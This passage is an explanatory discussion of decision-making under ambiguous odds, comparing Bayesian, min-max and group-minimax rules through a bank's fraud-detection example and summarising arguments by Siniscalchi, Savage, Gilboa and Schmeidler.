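A bank could have the same problem. Suppose it is sure that each day there is a 30% chance that all the attackers are burst attackers and a 70% chance that all are thieves. It leaves B alone and expects to pay 3,700. Each morning an informant names one of the types, but the bank has no idea whether the informant is always right, always wrong or something in between. After either tip, the chance of burst attackers could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. If the bank updates every prior in its set and guards against the worst,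 it adopts the min-max rule and pays 4,000, which is 300 a day more than if it had never heard the tips. A Bayesian bank that thinks the informant is as likely to be wrong as right ignores the tips and expects to pay 3,700.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that the refusal of information reflects a wish for commitment. Someone who could commit to a plan would never lose by receiving information, because the plan could be to ignore it. People who can't commit have to weigh the value of information against the risk that they will later abandon their plan. He compared the refusal to a smoker's throwing away his cigarettes.

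More generally, Siniscalchi argues that theorists can't combine complete freedom in modelling attitudes to unknown odds, people who carry out their plans, and people who decide by looking only at what can still happen. Some theorists give up the third, so a person's beliefs after news depend on what the person had planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes sunk costs matter. In their example, a person can pay to increase the prize for yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the payment has no further effect, yet someone who paid may go on to bet on red while someone who didn't bets on black. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings but sees no logical inconsistency in the approach. He thinks their embarrassment at such choices reflects their own preference and proves nothing about other people's rationality.

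The argument about free information should worry a bank less than a gambler, because a bank can commit to a detection rule for a month before it reads any tips. Staff must then follow the rule even though it will look wrong to them every morning, so a fraud team that uses a range of priors needs a policy on when staff may change the rule in response to new evidence.

### Why a Bayesian might still want a guarantee

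Savage's agent maximises expected utility, which need not fall in proportion to money lost. Suppose the bank believes there is a 10% chance that all the day's attackers are burst attackers and a 90% chance that all are thieves, and that a cost above 5,000 would ruin the firm. With $b=0$, the bank faces a 10% chance of losing 5,800. A Bayesian who cares about ruin will therefore guard B, even though $q$ is only 0.1.

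How strictly to guard against the worst type depends on how bad ruin would be. Setting $b=4/15$ lowers the expected cost of a burst day to 5,000, but the actual cost can still be higher by chance. The table assumes a separate random draw for each payment.

| $b$ | Expected cost at $q=0.1$ | Expected cost of a burst day | Chance that a burst day costs over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 | 5,800 | 100% |
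| 0.27 | 3,500 | 5,000 | about 50% |
| 0.4 | 3,700 | 4,600 | about 6% |
| 0.5 | 3,850 | 4,300 | about 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 4,000 | under 0.01% |

If ruin is as bad as losing 100,000, the best choice is $b\approx0.5$. If it is as bad as losing 10 million, the bank should use the min-max rule. The entropic measure is a smoother version of this idea, since minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility for a bank whose utility falls exponentially with cost. Both the entropic measure and fear of ruin change the rule only because the uncertainty affects all 100 attackers at once.

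A Bayesian can also want a guarantee because other people have to accept the rule. Suppose one manager thinks $q$ is 0.1 and another thinks it is 0.6. Savage's postulates determine what each should choose alone, but not which rule they should share. Both can check that the min-max rule costs 4,000, whatever they believe about $q$. After a bad day, a team that used the Bayesian rule has to defend its estimate of $q$ to an auditor, whereas a team that used the min-max rule has to defend only its list of types and its costs. For a similar reason, TU Delft (2010) recommends the regret criterion in its lecture slides for elected politicians who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

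Savage reinterpreted minimax as a rule for groups. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out how much worse each proposal is than the option they would have chosen, and the group picks the proposal for which the largest of these losses is smallest. For the two managers this gives $b=0.24$, which each of them thinks costs 360 a day more than necessary. Savage criticised the rule as undemocratic, because the number of people who hold an opinion has no effect on the result. If nine more managers thought $q$ was 0.1, the group would still choose $b=0.24$ because of the one who thinks it is 0.6.

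If attackers choose their type after seeing the detection rule, a Bayesian has a further reason to guard against the worst type, because the prior over types then depends on the rule.

To a Bayesian, unknown odds alone don't justify paying for a guarantee. Suppose the mix doesn't react to the rule, the bank cares only about its average cost, and one person decides. One bank knows that $q$ is 0.1. Another thinks $q$ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, but its best estimate is also 0.1. Savage's theory gives both banks the same rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory allows the second bank to guard B as well, at a cost of 900 a day by its best estimate.

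Siniscalchi would call this a matter of taste, like an aversion to risk. A gambler choosing between urns is entitled to such tastes, but a fraud team is spending other people's money. Unless the team can point to steep losses, colleagues who disagree about the odds or attackers who switch, the 900 a day relieves it of having to rely on its estimate but doesn't benefit the bank's owners.
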